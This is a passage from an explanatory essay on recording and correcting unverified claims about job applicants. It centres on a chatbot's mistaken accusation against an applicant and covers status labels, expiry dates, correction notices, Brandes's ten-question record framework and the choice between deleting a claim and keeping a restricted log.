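The easiest check is often to ask the applicant. She is a very good source on whether she ever worked for the council, though not an independent one on whether she falsified her expenses. An employer can confirm her answer about working there from payslips or a reference.

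### Showing the status when someone decides

The software could prevent a claim from being copied into a summary without its status, so that Marsh's interview panel would have seen "not checked" in the same line as "integrity concern". This would also add clutter to the page and draw some unwelcome attention to the accusation.

Readers may still ignore a label that marks a claim as unverified. In the experiments described earlier, labels changed some models' decisions but not others', and warning people that a confession was fake only partly undid the confession's effect on them.

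The employer could withhold a damaging claim from the panel until somebody has confirmed it. One person in the personnel department would handle unchecked claims, and the panel would receive only the results. A claim's status would then determine who sees it, so it would no longer matter whether the panel paid attention to labels. This needs a second member of staff, and a panel that appoints a fraudster may complain that nobody warned it. Match scores should also leave out unchecked claims, since a number can't show that a claim behind it is unverified.

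### Setting an expiry date

An entry needs the date the event happened and the date somebody recorded it. Without both, readers can mistake one for the other, as in Daniel Price's file. The entry also needs an expiry date, after which it stops counting unless someone checks it again.

Some claims, such as "is under investigation", expire when a particular event occurs rather than on a set date. The record of such a claim should state what must remain true and who will check whether it still is. Two weeks may be long enough before an unchecked claim about an applicant expires, since by then the employer will either have checked it or not intend to.

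Expiry dates require staff to repeat checks, and they will remove some information that is still accurate. They have long been used, as in the American seven-year limit on reporting most adverse information. The experimental support is indirect, because Kwon's tests showed the harm an outdated promotion can do but not whether an expiry date would have prevented it. An expiry date would not have helped if the promotion had been reversed the day after it was recorded.

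PROV can record that an entry has expired or been destroyed, which Moreau and Missier call invalidation. A file can therefore show that an entry has lapsed even though its text still exists.

### Sending corrections to every recipient

A list of recipients would have let the housing association correct the copies of Marsh's flag as well as the original, if someone had updated the list each time the claim left the file. The links in a provenance record can partly serve the same purpose, because staff can trace the flag back to the chatbot and then find every entry derived from the chatbot's answer.

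Sending the correction isn't the end of the work. If five recipients each have a 90% chance of acting on it, the chance that all five do so is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59%. The employer therefore has to ask for confirmation and chase the people who don't reply. Inside one organisation it is easier to send colleagues a link to the entry instead of the text, since a correction then reaches everyone who opens the link. An outside agency will usually want its own copy, and an email that somebody has forwarded may not be on any list.

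News agencies know who their subscribers are and have long sent them corrections through the same feed as the original story. A personnel department has no such feed, so it would have to compile a list of recipients from individual emails.

The notice should correct the record without repeating the accusation. "Marsh was not linked to the expenses inquiry" introduces the accusation to anyone who had missed it, so a better wording is "Delete entry 3 in Marsh's file, which concerns another person." The notice should also go to anyone who used the claim in a decision, with a request to reconsider that decision.

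### Complete records and true records

Under all these rules, an employer would have many fields to fill in, and software could check that none was missing. Brandes examined how useful such a check is for any record of a decision that gives an uncertain claim a status, such as "accepted" or "released". Brandes argues that the record should let a stranger explain the status, see how far to rely on it, work through the decision again, and challenge it. This requires answers to ten questions, which are simplified here.

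1. What did someone claim, and who claimed it?
2. Why was the matter still open?
3. What material did the decision rest on?
4. Who or what decided?
5. Which rule applied, and how?
6. What status resulted, where does it apply, and until when?
7. What does the status not establish?
8. What has to remain true for it to hold?
9. Can someone repeat the decision, and which parts can't they repeat?
10. Where can someone challenge it, and on what grounds?

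Marsh's "integrity flag: yes" answers only part of the sixth question. Offices are most likely to skip the seventh, but answering it would have helped her most. An answer such as "This does not establish that an inquiry took place or that it concerned this applicant" is hard to misread.

To test automatic checks, Brandes invented three records, one each about a label in a dataset, permission to publish an image, and a change in a clinical trial registry. The tests used 164 defective copies of these records, each with one fault. The first check tested only whether a record had the right format.

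| Fault | Copies | Rejected by the format check |
|---|---|---|
| A required part is missing | 51 | 51 |
| An answer is blank | 60 | 0 |
| A field needed for that type of decision is missing | 23 | 0 |
| Two parts of the record don't fit together | 30 | 0 |

The format check accepted a record in which all 19 fields for answering the questions were empty. Three further checks caught the other 113 faults, but this was inevitable because Brandes had designed the checks and the faults together. None of these figures estimates how often checks would catch faults in real files.

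For another test, Brandes took a true record and changed a split vote to a unanimous one. The false record was complete and passed every check. Even a careful reader could have detected the change only by comparing the record with something the decision-maker did not write, such as the voting system's own log. A second test record truthfully described a bad decision, in which a program had applied a rule to a case the rule did not cover. It also passed, but a reader who worked through the rule again would have found the mistake and could have used the record to help correct the decision.

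In Marsh's case, the chat history in the recruiter's account is the equivalent of the voting log. An employer could check whether its staff fill in the source field honestly by comparing a sample of entries with these chat histories.

People can fill in a required field without giving the required information. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must give reasons when they restrict a user's content and submit these to a public database. Brandes examined 25 such statements, one from each of 25 platforms. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, or 24 under a stricter reading. One platform had filled the compulsory field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another explained that it didn't know a date and had copied one in so that it could upload the statement.

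The sample has only 25 statements, 23 of them from a single day, and a language model did the coding before Brandes checked it. None of the statements mentions how to appeal, but the database has no field for that, and the law requires platforms to give the affected user this information separately. The statements are good evidence that a compulsory field can hold a useless answer, but weaker evidence of how often this happens.

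Brandes also cites a survey by Chappidi and others of 100 practitioners on the effects of keeping records for accountability. Most of those who had seen record-keeping change their organisation thought the change was for the better. Some described colleagues who adjusted or falsified records. In one account, colleagues changed records in bulk before an audit and then changed them back. Adding more fields would give such colleagues more to falsify, but they would also have more chances to contradict themselves.

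### Helen Marsh's entry as a full record

Under the first rule, the claim about Marsh would never have entered her applicant file, because the chatbot gave no source. The entry below belongs in a separate list of claims awaiting a check. The interview panel can't open that list. The dates and check results are invented.

| Field | Before checking | After a failed check | After a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
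| Original wording | "reportedly linked to" an expenses inquiry at a county council | Unchanged | Deleted |
| Origin | Chatbot, name and version; recruiter's question of 3 March; chat saved | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Source | None given | Newspaper article naming a Helen Marsh as a witness | Letter from the council, 11 March |
| Match with applicant | Name only | Name only; article gives another county | Different person |
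| Status | Not checked | Checked, not confirmed | False: mistaken identity |
| Checked by | Nobody | Recruiter, 5 March | Personnel manager, 12 March |
| Does not establish | That this applicant was involved, or that anyone did wrong | Unchanged | Anything about this applicant |
| Applicant's answer | Not yet asked | Not yet asked | Never worked for that council, 9 March |
| Permitted use | Checking only | Asking the applicant | None |
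| Expires | 17 March | 17 March | When the time for complaints ends |
| Sent to | Recruitment agency, 4 March | Agency told of new status, 5 March | Agency confirmed deletion, 13 March |

The middle column is the dangerous one because the recruiter has found a real article with the right name in it, and somebody in a hurry would take that for confirmation. The row on matching is there to prevent this. It would have been better not to send the claim to the agency on 4 March, but because the entry records that it was sent, the correction could be sent there too.

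Filling in all eleven fields might take five or ten minutes, far longer than typing "expenses inquiry". Most recruiters would decide that a vague remark from a chatbot doesn't justify the effort and would leave it out, which is a good result for claims like this one.

### Deleting the claim instead

An accusation can hurt the applicant even when it is clearly labelled as unverified. It may leak, a new manager may read it without the label, and a reader who understands the label may still feel uneasy about the applicant. If nobody has used or shared an unconfirmed claim by its expiry date, the employer gains little from keeping it and should delete both the entry and the saved chat.

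Once someone has shared the claim or acted on it, deleting it starts to protect the employer. Marsh could no longer find out why the panel preferred the other candidate, and nobody could tell the agency what to remove. The same chatbot could also repeat the confusion if another recruiter asked it about her next year, and the file would have no note that the council had already cleared it up.

A compromise is to delete the accusation from every working file and keep a short entry in a restricted log. The entry would record that on 12 March the association found a claim about Marsh to be false because it concerned another person. It would also list who had received the claim and which decision it might have affected, but would not repeat the claim. PROV allows for this, since a record's history can remain after the record is gone. If Marsh complained about the decision, she would need to know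 what the panel had read, so the association would have to keep the original wording under seal until the time for a complaint had passed.

The log is still a file about Marsh, and a careless reader could wonder why she is in it. Only a few people should be able to open it, and it needs its own deletion date.
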